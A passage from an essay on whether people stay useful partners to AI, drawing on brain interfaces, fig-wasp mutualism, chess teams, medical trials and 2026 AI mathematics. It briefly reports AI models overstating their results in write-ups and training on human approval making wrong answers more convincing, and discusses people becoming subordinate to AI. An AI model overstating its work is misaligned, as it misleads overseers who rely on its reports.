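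Clarke's reasons come from engineering. Evolution had to build the eye out of water and jelly, and it is a worse camera than the cheapest one in the shops. The body spends most of its energy tearing itself down and rebuilding. Electronic components are far faster than neurons, and machines can endure the centuries it would take to travel between the stars.

These are good reasons to think that machines make better spacecraft. They don't show that anyone would discard the organic part, since a person might keep a slow brain simply because it was theirs. Clarke must also assume that unions with a slow part would lose out to machines without one. People could stay merged for as long as they liked if the two never had to compete. But under competition, the difficulty in Licklider's caveat would return within the union, because the brain would no longer improve the result.

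The inventor Ray Kurzweil accepts something like Clarke's outcome but denies that it would be a loss. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted that people would merge with their technology, that most of their intelligence would eventually be non-biological, and that the result would still be human. Oreskovic (2026) reports in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* that he became an adviser in September 2026 to Subsense, a start-up whose brain interface would use nanoparticles taken in through the nose. Someone whose reasoning had gradually passed to a machine might well regard the machine as their own mind, even though it would be doing nearly all the thinking.

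### What brain interfaces can do in 2026

Musk wants people to merge with machines so that the two can communicate faster. He said in 2018 that Neuralink existed so that people could be "symbiotic with AI", and that fingers were too slow for this. Zheng and Meister (2024) quote the remark in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* to dispute it. In *The Merge*, a report based on eight years of visits to Neuralink, Vance says that Musk expects humans and machines to become one.

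So far Neuralink's implants serve a medical purpose. Fine threads record signals from the brain, and software turns them into commands. Noland Arbaugh, the first recipient, can move a cursor by thought. On 25 November 2026 the company announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had allowed it to begin a pivotal trial, a late-stage test that can support an application for approval. People with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyses them, may be eligible. More than 30 people had taken part in the company's work by then, but the device remains investigational (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*).

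Each thread also displaces some brain tissue, which makes it harder to add more. A patent that Neuralink received on 17 November describes another approach, in which neurons grown outside the body would lie on the surface of the brain and grow into it. A camera or electrodes would read the neurons and light would stimulate them, according to Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026). This is much closer to a biological union than wires are, though a patent doesn't show that the method works.

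Other companies are trying to avoid surgery. In June 2026 Meta presented Brain2Qwerty v2, which converts brain activity into text without an implant (Mirchandani, 2026, *Meta’s Brain2Qwerty v2 turns thoughts into text*). In *Why I’m leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, Bashkansky (2026) explains a move to Conduit, a start-up with the same aim. Bashkansky expects thought to become the main way of talking to AI within a couple of years, and expects AI to feel like "a natural, joyful extension of you".

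Many brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) are still slower than the hand. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, people conveyed roughly 5 to 6 bits per second with a mouse and less than half a bit per second with the Brainfingers device. (One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options.) Implants are faster. Zheng and Meister cite one that decoded imagined handwriting at 90 characters a minute and another that decoded attempted speech at up to 62 words a minute, about half the speed of a fast typist. These speeds greatly help people who can't speak or move, but they don't yet give anyone else a reason to have brain surgery.

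### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister dispute Musk's assumption that people think much faster than they can type or talk. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist conveys about 10 bits per second. Someone speaking at the pace recommended for a lecture conveys about 13.

The speed of the fingers and tongue might limit these figures, so Zheng and Meister also look at tasks that separate taking in information from acting on it. In one contest, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it blindfolded. The cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possible arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. A recent record-holder studied it for about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second with hardly any contribution from the hands. Their other estimates range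 from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to as many as 50 for recognising objects. Ten bits per second is therefore a round figure, but the senses collect about a billion, so the gap is too wide for the rounding to matter.

If deciding is the slow step, a faster connection between brain and computer won't speed it up. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain will communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, and suggest he use a telephone instead. Machines don't have this limit. If one person divided 10 bits per second equally among a thousand AI agents, each agent would get one yes-or-no decision every 100 seconds and could do a good deal of unsupervised work in between.

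Critics have questioned the figure, but their objections give little support to Musk's plan. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told the New York Times (Zimmer, 2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip, and that including them would give a vastly higher rate. But those signals don't help a person supervise an AI, and Sauerbrei found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks.

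Matt Angle of the implant company Paradromics accepts that people decide slowly, but thinks they want an interface to do more than transmit their decisions. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, he imagines a fairground game in which a player throws a basketball into the left hoop when a screen shows a cat and the right hoop when it shows a dog. Each picture requires a one-bit decision. A paralysed player could say "left" and let a robot throw, but would miss out on the aiming, the movement and the fun. This is a good argument for implants that carry a lot of data, but it has no bearing on whether the wearer could keep up with a machine.

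Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, leaves more room for improvement. The existing estimates all come from people using ordinary bodies, and the brain might form plans faster than the body can express them. Nobody knows how much faster. But a brain also holds many things its owner doesn't mean to say or do. Several candidate words may be active at once, and a person may prepare a movement and then cancel it. Somebody has to select what counts as the message, and that takes time however many electrodes there are. Jiang therefore expects real gains from better interfaces at first and much smaller ones later.

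In Bashkansky's picture of 2027, a system skips that selection. Someone wearing a headband is making coffee and briefly thinks about the next day's lunch with a job candidate. An AI agent detects the thought, predicts that an updated chart would be useful for the conversation, and starts work on it without being asked. The guess may be good, but the extra speed comes from predicting what the wearer would want, and the wearer decides less as the system relies more on such predictions.

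Speed may matter less than Musk supposes, though. Ten bits are enough to choose one option out of 1,024, and a short sentence can draw on a lot of knowledge that speaker and listener already share. A three-second request for a cheaper malaria drug can keep a thousand agents busy for a year. Licklider also knew that people were "narrow-band devices", and he wanted them for their questions and judgement. But a person who gives short instructions and waits for results is in the position of a client who commissions a house. That position doesn't require an implant, and it may be a good one to hold.

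### Why figs and wasps stay together

Even a slow partner might remain in a partnership if the two sides were bound together in other ways, as they are in nature. Licklider used the fig tree and its insect as his model but mentioned only that each needed the other. Biologists have found that mutual need alone doesn't explain why such partnerships last.

The insect is a tiny wasp. The female enters a fig, pollinates its flowers and lays eggs in some of the ovules that could otherwise have become seeds. A wasp that didn't carry pollen would save effort, and her descendants should spread until the trees had no pollinators left. *A Role for Parasites in Stabilising the Fig-Pollinator Mutualism* (Dunn, Segar and colleagues, 2008) describes the general puzzle that cheats should outcompete partners that cooperate. The danger is real, since "cheater" wasps also breed in figs, and *Diversity and metabolic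 potentials of microbial communities* compares them with pollinating wasps.

Part of the explanation is that cheating is penalised. In experiments K. Charlotte Jandér and Allen Herre reported in 2010, fig trees penalised wasps that failed to pollinate, for instance by dropping the unpollinated fig with the larvae still inside. Jandér later took part in a field experiment on a related conflict, over the sex of the wasps' offspring. Only female wasps carry pollen, so the tree benefits from daughters, while the mother often does better with more sons. The experiment, reported by Li, Peng and colleagues (2016) in *Selective resource allocation may promote a sex ratio in pollinator fig wasps*, used unmated wasps, which can lay only male eggs. They had fewer offspring than mated wasps, possibly because the tree directs fewer resources to figs full of males.

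Outsiders can help too. Dunn and colleagues found that parasitic wasps, which attack through the wall of the fig, make the outer ovules dangerous for a pollinator's young. Pollinators therefore favour the inner ovules, leaving the outer ones to produce seeds.

The partners' interests are still not identical. According to *Interference Competition and High Temperatures Reduce the Virulence of Fig Wasps*, a mutualism lasts only as long as each side gains more by investing in its partner than in itself. It breaks down when cheats escape the penalty, or when one side can get what it needs more easily alone. In his caveat, Licklider predicted that the computer would be able to do the latter.

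Partners' interests align much more closely when they pass to the next generation together. Young fig wasps fly off to other trees, so they have no stake in the later life of the tree where they grew up. Mitochondria, which supply most of a cell's energy, by contrast travel from mother to child inside the egg. A mitochondrion that ruins its cell generally dies with it.

Mitochondria also show what one partner can lose in such a close union. Their ancestors were free-living bacteria that joined with another microbe, an archaeon. The partnership has lasted well over a billion years, but mitochondria have lost most of their ancestors' genes and can no longer live alone, while the archaeon gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the whole cell.

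### A new individual, and who would control it

The evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg asked in the journal PNAS in September 2025 whether people and AI could merge into a new evolutionary individual. Bownds (2025), *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, reproduces their opening argument, which starts from past evolutionary mergers, such as those of genes into chromosomes and of single cells into bodies. After each merger, natural selection acted on the whole as well as on the parts. If people and AI came to depend on each other deeply enough, selection might begin to act on them together.

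Rainey and Hochberg call the idea that people and machines would merge speculative but see early signs of it. AI already affects whom people meet and which jobs they get, people train AI and then adjust to it, and many people rely on it for memory and decisions. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, describes the future they envision, in which people would supply reproduction and energy while AI acted as the informational hub.

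To merge with AI, people would have to pass the pairing on to their children as well as depend on it. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, had already suggested copying the algorithms on parents' devices to the devices their children receive. Children would then inherit a human-AI pairing that resembled their parents', and pairings that did well would become more common. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, adds that AI might instead reproduce by itself and become tied to people later, as the ancestor of the mitochondrion did with its host. Today's large language models are not passed from parents to children in this way, and they do not reproduce by themselves. Developers retrain and update them, so the models can change the conditions in which people live without forming a lineage with anyone.

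Natural selection on families would also be very slow. A human generation takes about 25 years or more, while companies replace their leading AI models within months, so AI would have changed beyond recognition before selection had much effect. Rainey describes a faster process. A business could store its routines, training and decision-making methods in an AI system, copy that system to a new site and recruit new staff around it. Competition would then favour the businesses whose copies did best, and those businesses would tend to keep employees who complied with the system.

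Rainey argues that nothing in evolutionary theory guarantees that the lineage which starts such a union will end up controlling it. Control would go to whichever part was best placed to coordinate reproduction, development and the flow of information, and having made the AI would not protect people. They could end up like the mitochondrion, "essential but subordinate".

One partner can do the reproducing without controlling it. Mitochondria still divide, but the cell's nucleus largely controls their division. Rainey describes a borderline case in which institutions allow people to have children only in conjunction with particular AI systems. People would still do all the reproducing, but those systems, or whoever ran them, would strongly influence who had children.

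Hochberg is calmer about this. He says that many of life's great transitions involved a loss of autonomy yet produced more complex and stable forms of organisation. That is true of the whole, but its stability is no comfort to the people who would lose their autonomy as parts of it. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, argues that a human-AI pair could have some of the properties of an evolutionary individual without being a single mind. The people in it would then remain separate subjects who could resent their position, and their loss could not be justified as a gain for a larger self. Unlike the bacteria that became mitochondria, however, people have a choice. Rainey and Hochberg think the outcome depends less on the technology than on how societies and governments shape the relationship.

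### Which conditions people and AI meet today

| What holds a mutualism together | Fig tree and wasp | Cell and mitochondrion | People and AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side can reproduce without the other | Yes | Yes | AI needs people to build and power it; people can have children without AI |
| Cheating costs the cheat | Trees penalise wasps that don't pollinate | A mitochondrion that ruins its cell generally dies with it | Developers can retrain or withdraw a model if they notice the fault |
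| The partners pass to the next generation together | No | Yes, in the egg | Hardly at all |

The relationship between people and machines favours people for now, because machines depend on them much as Kemeny described. Butler foresaw that this would end if machines could reproduce without human help. People's growing reliance on AI for memory and decisions makes life without AI harder for people, but it doesn't make AI depend on them.

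People and AI are far from meeting the condition of joint inheritance. Parents pass on devices, subscriptions and settings, which Rainey counts as a small beginning. But a single model may serve many millions of users, so it can fail one family badly and still be widely used. Tying each model to one household or firm would give the two a common fate, but would also make it harder for the people to leave.

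Penalties are the condition that people meet best, because developers control the computing power that models run on, much as the tree controls the figs. The tree can base its penalty on whether pollen arrived, since an unpollinated flower sets no seed whatever the wasp does. Developers have a harder job because they often have to judge a model's work by how good it looks, and Wen and colleagues found that training on human approval can make wrong answers more convincing. Where that happens, developers penalize only the models whose cheating they can detect.

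## Whether people still add anything when the machine is better

Licklider expected people and computers to cooperate because together they would think better than either could alone, not because inheritance or penalties would keep them paired. Researchers now call this joint advantage complementarity. It can exist even when the machine is the better thinker, since the person may notice mistakes the machine makes. But the person may also overrule the machine when the machine is right.

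### When a weaker partner helps

Suppose a machine answers a question correctly with probability a, and a person reviews each answer and may change it. The person rescues a share r of the machine's errors and spoils a share s of its correct answers. The pair is then right with probability

a + r(1 − a) − sa.

Here r(1 − a) is the accuracy gained when the person corrects the machine's errors, and sa is the accuracy lost when the person changes its right answers to wrong ones. The pair beats the machine only if the gain exceeds the loss, so r/s must be greater than a/(1 − a). That threshold is 9 for a machine that is right 90 per cent of the time and 99 for one that is right 99 per cent of the time.

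If a machine gets 90 of 100 questions right, and a person reviewing its answers rescues 5 of the 10 errors but spoils 8 of the 90 correct answers, the pair scores 87, three fewer than the machine alone. The person removes half the errors and spoils fewer than one in eleven correct answers, but there are nine times as many correct answers to spoil as errors to rescue. The rescue rate r would therefore have to be more than nine times the spoil rate s for the person to improve the score, and here r/s is about 5.6.

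A person whose skill never changes can therefore go from helping to harming because the machine improves. At 99 per cent accuracy, even someone who rescued every error would have to spoil fewer than one correct answer in 99. To help, the person needs to know when to intervene, but doesn't need to be better than the machine. The machine can help by marking the answers it is less sure of. Suppose it gets 90 of 100 answers right and marks 20 as doubtful, of which 12 are right and 8 wrong. Among those 20, the threshold falls to 1.5, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. A person who checks only the doubtful answers, rescues 4 of the 8 errors and spoils 2 of the 12 correct answers raises the number of correct answers from 90 to 92.

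The formula assumes that the question is already set and that the person acts only after the machine has answered. It leaves out deciding what to work on and guiding a long project, which matter more in research than in marking answers right or wrong.

### Chess teams

Chess has the longest record of such partnerships. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. A year later Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, with a computer beside each of them. The match ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 a month earlier without machines. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) explained that the computers had cancelled his advantage in calculating tactics.

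In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament that any combination of people and computers could enter. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it using three computers, ahead of grandmasters who also had strong machines. Kasparov concluded that a good process mattered more than a strong player or a strong computer. The amateurs seem to have known which positions their programs misjudged and had them search those positions more deeply. In the formula's terms, they corrected many of the programs' errors and replaced few good moves with worse ones, so teams could still beat a lone machine eight years after Deep Blue's victory.

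The advantage faded as the programs improved, though nobody can say exactly when it ended. A person can now hardly do better than defer to the program, as Narayanan and Kapoor concede. In correspondence chess, where players may consult programs for days over a move, almost every game in recent world championship finals has ended in a draw. The players still choose openings and decide which lines the computer should examine, but this work rarely changes the result.

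People may stop contributing sooner in chess than in science or engineering. Chess has fixed rules and a single measure of success, and it is probably a draw if both sides play perfectly. As play nears perfection, there is little left for a person or a machine to add, whereas science and engineering have no such limit in sight.

### Decisions and diagnoses

Experiments in other fields show a similar pattern. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published from 2020 to mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. When people were better than the AI, working with it improved their performance, but when the AI was better, the pair tended to do worse than the AI alone. The pairs did relatively well at creating things such as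 text and poorly at choosing between options. The AI systems in these experiments are long out of date, but the result is what the formula predicts, and better systems raise the threshold a person has to meet.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo, Hom and colleagues, 2024) reports an extreme example of people gaining almost nothing from a machine that outperformed them. Fifty doctors diagnosed up to six written cases each. Half could use GPT-4 along with their usual reference works, and the other half had only the reference works. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and those without it 74, although GPT-4 alone scored 16 points more than the doctors without it.

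Part of the problem was that nobody had designed how people and machines would work together, and later trials had better results. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, Goh, Gallo, Strong and colleagues (2025) asked 92 doctors how they would manage patients, where there is often no single correct answer. GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) had 70 clinicians and a model form opinions independently, and the model then summarised where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored 85 per cent when they saw the model's opinion first and 82 per cent when they gave their own first, compared with 75 per cent when they used ordinary resources.

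In both trials the model alone did about as well as the doctors who used it. In the second it scored 90 per cent, and the difference between its score and that of the doctors using it could have been due to chance. Better design stopped the doctors from wasting the model's advice but did not help them improve on it. However, the trials used written cases, in which somebody had already examined the patient and decided which facts to record, work that a doctor on a ward also has to do.

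*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports on a Swedish trial of radiologists working with AI, which included more than 105,000 women. In one group, AI sorted the scans by risk, so that one radiologist read most of them and two read the riskiest. Screening found 338 cancers in this group, against 262 in the group where two radiologists read every scan without AI, and the radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings. This is strong evidence for using AI in screening. But no group had AI deciding alone, so the trial can't show how much the radiologists added. Hospitals have good reasons not to test AI alone, and for the same reasons it will often be unclear when people have stopped adding anything.

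People may also become less able to rescue errors when they rely on a machine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined Polish clinics that had begun to use AI to find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before the clinics adopted it and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so something else may explain the drop. If the effect is real, r falls while a rises, and both changes weaken the case for the partnership.

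### Paid work and AI research

On longer jobs, people still have plenty of AI work to fix. The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time met that standard on 2.5 per cent of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2.

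At that level the threshold in the formula is only about 0.7. A reviewer would improve the results even if they rescued 35 per cent of the failures and spoiled 45 per cent of the successes. Almost any competent professional can do better than that, so people working with these agents should easily improve the results. The same reviewer would make the results much worse if the agent succeeded nine times in ten. The agents do not succeed that often yet, but they closed much of the gap in thirteen months.

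In AI research itself, machines are further behind on at least one demanding test. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Two newer models that already knew of the method did better but still did not fully solve the task. People therefore still supplied the important idea. They also had to read the results sceptically, because the models' write-ups overstated what they had achieved.

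Both tests measure what AI does alone after somebody has written the brief. They show how much a human partner could still improve the work, but not whether the partner would actually improve it.

### What people did in the mathematics of 2026

In mathematics, the room for people to add something has shrunk very fast. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results, which is more than mathematicians had resolved from 1992 to 2025. The earlier record for a single year was four. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples, which a fast machine could find by searching, made up a smaller share of AI results than of human ones.

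How much people contributed to these results matters for Licklider's forecast, and it varied a good deal. In August 2026 OpenAI published solutions to ten major mathematics problems. An internal version of its Astra model found the arguments, using tokens that would have cost about $2,000 on the company's existing service. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that people prepared the manuscripts with the same model, which then translated the proofs into a formal language. People had also chosen the problems, apparently with some taste.

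The results OpenAI released on 6 October involved less human help. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the company gave a model about 4,000 open problems and published 372 results, of which 63 per cent were full solutions and another 27 per cent solved special cases. Each took about three hours of computing on average, which they very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000. OpenAI said that almost all the results came from a single agent and a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). Within four days the company had withdrawn three proofs and another 14 had needed repairs, which is not unusual for difficult mathematics.

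By these figures the model fully solved about 6 per cent of the problems it received. That left thousands of problems on which a mathematician could still try a good idea. People had not solved those problems either, so it doesn't follow that they would do better than the model.

People had also contributed to the October results in another way, years before anyone wrote the prompts. The mathematician Roman Sauer had a favourite trick of replacing one kind of geometric object with another from a different field. He used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, which Hannah Alpert extended in a later paper. Sauer found that OpenAI's solutions to two unrelated problems used both papers, and told Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that he was stunned. This contribution is real, but it resembles an inheritance more than a partnership, because the machine can keep using it without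 further help from anyone.

### The Riemann hypothesis

A mathematician was much more closely involved in the most famous result of the year. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's Claude models. The hypothesis concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers, and it had been open for more than 150 years.

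Alpöge published his own account of the work alongside it. He had planned since his student days to attack the problem and had tried to learn every tool it might require. One of his contributions was to recognise an idea in an unexpected place, OpenAI's October results, where he immediately saw that one argument was a weak form of a method by the mathematician Stepanov. That method proves an analogous statement in a neighbouring, easier setting. He and Claude got two quite different ideas to work together in a toy version of the problem, and he steered them towards the corresponding situation in the real one.

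From there, Alpöge writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The argument had to repeat a construction called a theta lift many times, and Claude suggested how many: the square root of X, for a sum over the numbers up to X. Much of the rest lies in a branch of number theory that Alpöge says he has not mastered well, and he warns that his description of those parts partly paraphrases Claude's summary. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that the timeline runs about six weeks, from 6 October to 16 November.

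People had an even smaller part in checking it. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The volunteers who maintain Lean's mathematical library certified it the next day, as the Lean and Mathlib communities describe in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts in number theory had already vetted the library's formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly that statement, and several separately written programs checked the reasoning. People had to understand only the statement, which is short. In June, by contrast, 30 mathematicians had met at Harvard to grade AI answers to ten research problems by hand. Seven of the ten got a passing grade across four AI systems, Johnson reported in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*.

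| Result | Who chose the problem | Who found the argument | Who checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten results, August 2026 | People at OpenAI | The model | The model wrote formal proofs for software to check |
| 372 results, October 2026 | OpenAI, from about 4,000 open problems | The model, almost always from one prompt | Software for 42 per cent of them; otherwise readers |
| Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 | Alpöge | Alpöge set the direction; Claude supplied most of the later steps | Software, after people had vetted the statement |

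Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, argues that AI could not have produced the proof alone, because an exceptionally talented mathematician guided the whole process over months. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expects people to remember the proof as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken them in arguably the hardest kind of thinking. Both can be right, since Alpöge's account supports Marcus on the early stages, when the project needed someone to see which ideas belonged together, and Yates on the later ones.

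Marcus's claim that AI could not have done it alone is harder to assess, because we can't know from a single success with a human guide what would have happened without one. Some of the October results were also of the highest theoretical interest, and almost all of that batch needed no guide. Even if Marcus is right about November, his claim may not stay true for long. Howlett reported in *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* that in August Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis and had only made progress on a related problem. A week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a proof in about 2035.

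The episode also fits Licklider's division of labour only in part. Alpöge chose the goal and the general approach, but Claude proposed some of the decisive ideas and other programs judged the outcome, and Licklider had left both of those tasks to people. Machines now sometimes review people's arguments, too. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) records that another mathematician's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written by hand, became public on the day of Alpöge's announcement, and that readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours.

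### Whether understanding is the goal

Many mathematicians reply that results were never the purpose of mathematics. On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They included Terence Tao, Peter Scholze and Maryna Viazovska. Howlett reports in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline* that the declaration came a week after AI had solved one of the field's biggest problems. Within a week of its publication, more than 7,000 people had signed it.

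The Fields medallists accept that AI can solve important open problems. They object to AI companies using such problems as a benchmark, because solving them is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *25 Fields-Medaillen gegen das Benchmark-Rennen*). In the past, whoever solved a famous problem had usually found a new method, which other mathematicians then discussed and simplified until graduate students, and eventually undergraduates, could learn it. If a machine produces the answer without that process, the problem is solved but mathematicians don't understand the subject any better.

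The declaration also says why people would still have work to do when AI finds correct and original ideas. According to *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026) ("25 Fields medallists issue a joint warning"), from the Chinese business outlet 第一财经, the medallists hold that ideas from AI cannot come alive unless mathematicians develop them and fit them into the rest of mathematics. They also worry about students, who attempt problems largely to acquire the abilities that research demands. Without a reason to struggle with problems, people won't acquire those abilities, and in time fewer of them could understand what the machines produce.

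The Riemann proof gave them an example two months later. Alpöge estimates that it would fill more than 250,000 pages if written out, and he says he has not yet mastered it. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist who works on formal proofs, as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Tao had already argued that mathematicians should care less about being first and more about digesting each result until it has "its right proof rather than its first proof". Alpöge expects much shorter arguments soon and intends to help explain them.

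The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They propose that an argument counts as a proof only if people can share it, follow it and gain insight from it. By that definition, the interim of human-machine partnership can't end in mathematics, because a machine whose arguments people couldn't understand would no longer be producing proofs. But a definition can't keep people in the partnership. Even if Alpöge's 17 million lines don't count as a proof, the Riemann hypothesis is true, and a physicist or cryptographer can rely on it.

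Timothy Nguyen, who works on AI at Google DeepMind, makes a more practical objection in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but says that what counts as understanding keeps changing. Some human proofs, such as the classification of finite simple groups, already run to thousands of pages that no one person can fully absorb. He says many mathematicians may have to work together to interpret an AI proof, as they did with the classification. The historical point is fair, but it doesn't address the worry about pace, since the group theorists had decades.

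The medallists are surely right that understanding is a large part of what mathematicians want. But if the aim is for people to understand something, they are needed in the way an audience is needed at a lecture. It doesn't follow that they help to produce the explanation. A machine might be better than any professor at both finding the right proof and teaching it. People would then be trying to understand what the machines were saying, as Turing foresaw, but with a patient teacher to help them.

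In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects that once mathematicians understood the new ideas in all 372 October papers, they could use them for all sorts of new things, some of them practical. He takes this as a reason to keep human understanding at the centre, except for anyone who is happy to have AI do the understanding and applying too. If that works, people would no longer need to understand the ideas to get further results, so they would have to want understanding for its own sake, as most mathematicians evidently do.

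Professional Go players kept competing after machines surpassed them, because Go is a contest between people. Mathematics, by contrast, is cumulative, as djbinder points out, and a theorem stays proved. A mathematician who rediscovers the Riemann proof next year may learn a great deal, but will not have added it to what is known.

### Choosing the question

Choosing what to work on is separate from helping to answer it. In all three cases in the table, people chose the problem, or at least the list. Part of that work doesn't show in the results. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of problems scattered through his papers, some of them ambiguous. Thomas Bloom collected them on a website and worked out the most sensible version of each, as Quanta Magazine described in August 2026. Without that work, a machine could answer a version of the question that nobody meant to ask.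 Epoch AI also relied on mathematicians' opinions to grade the significance of each problem in its collection, according to *About FrontierMath*.

Choosing a question takes two abilities, and machines could surpass people in only one of them. That one is predicting which questions are likely to lead somewhere, which good researchers do well but a machine could learn to do better. AI already does some of this work. Leech and colleagues measured the October results partly against an AI-generated ranking of the top 500 open problems. A machine that had read everything might also see sooner than Alpöge did that an argument about one problem could be used to solve another.

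A person also decides what they want to know. Alpöge worked on the Riemann hypothesis because it had been sacred to him since childhood, and being better at number theory would not have enabled anyone to correct him about that. People can keep making this kind of choice whatever abilities they lose, but the choice does not contribute to the result, just as a patron who commissions a symphony adds nothing to the music.

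In October some mathematicians complained that they had lost even this choice. The Association for Human Mathematics condemned OpenAI's release, saying "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson compared this to G. H. Hardy asking Ramanujan who had asked for all his bizarre identities. The comparison is mostly fair, since people don't need permission to prove what they like. But the association had noticed that the people who used to choose the problems now have less influence over what mathematics gets done, because a company that can try 4,000 problems at once for a few hundred dollars each doesn't need to choose between them.

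### How to tell that the interim is over

In late 2026, most fields are still in the interim that Licklider predicted, when people and computers work together, and in some fields computers contribute less than he described. Agents fail at most freelance projects, and people still had the better idea in Epoch AI's test of research on training methods. In mathematics the interim is ending unevenly. Many well-stated problems can now be solved with a single prompt, but the hardest result so far came from a partnership that the person led at the start and the machine led by the end. People still make most of the choices, and nearly all of the understanding they value is still to come.

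One way to test whether people still add anything is to give the same unsolved problems to a machine alone, to the same machine with a leading expert, and to the same machine with a competent outsider, all with equal computing budgets. If the expert's team did better than the outsider's, human knowledge would still be improving the results. If both teams only matched the machine, people would no longer be adding to the result, at least on questions that somebody else had set. This test would give better evidence than the amount of AI mathematics or its famous successes. Submissions to some areas of mathematics doubled in less than a year, but *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) concludes that the value of AI's contributions is hard to quantify. Famous successes are poor evidence because people remember the person who guided the machine but never see the machine try without one.

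The test would have to be large. If each arm tackled 200 problems and typically solved half, chance alone would often produce a gap of about ten problems between two equally good arms, enough to hide a small but useful human contribution. Giving every arm the same problems and comparing the results problem by problem would help. The experimenters should also let each team settle on its best way of working first, since the medical trials show how much a poor arrangement can waste. They should repeat the test with newer models, because a single tie might come from a bad year for the experts.

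AI companies could run a cheaper version with records they already hold. When a mathematician works with a model for weeks, the log shows each point at which the person changed its course. A company could restart the model at that point many times without the person's message and see how often it found the way by itself. If Claude reached the right setting for the Riemann hypothesis in one run out of a thousand, Alpöge's steering was close to indispensable. If it got there in half of them, he mostly saved it some time. (Whether people would still be worth employing to save a machine's time is a question of comparative advantage, and depends on what else the machine could be doing.)

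Researchers can't tell from logs whether people still choose questions well. To find out, they would need experts and machines to each draw up a list of new problems, and the same system to work on both lists. Mathematicians who didn't know which list a problem came from would then judge which answers had proved useful. The medallists say that some mathematical ideas take decades or even centuries to become widely used tools, so the machines tested would be obsolete long before the mathematicians could judge the results.

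## Whether a partnership lasts when one side stops needing the other

Suppose the tests showed that even a leading expert no longer improved a machine's results. The machine would have lost one reason to keep working with people, and whether the partnership lasted would depend on its other reasons.

### Hume's weaker creatures

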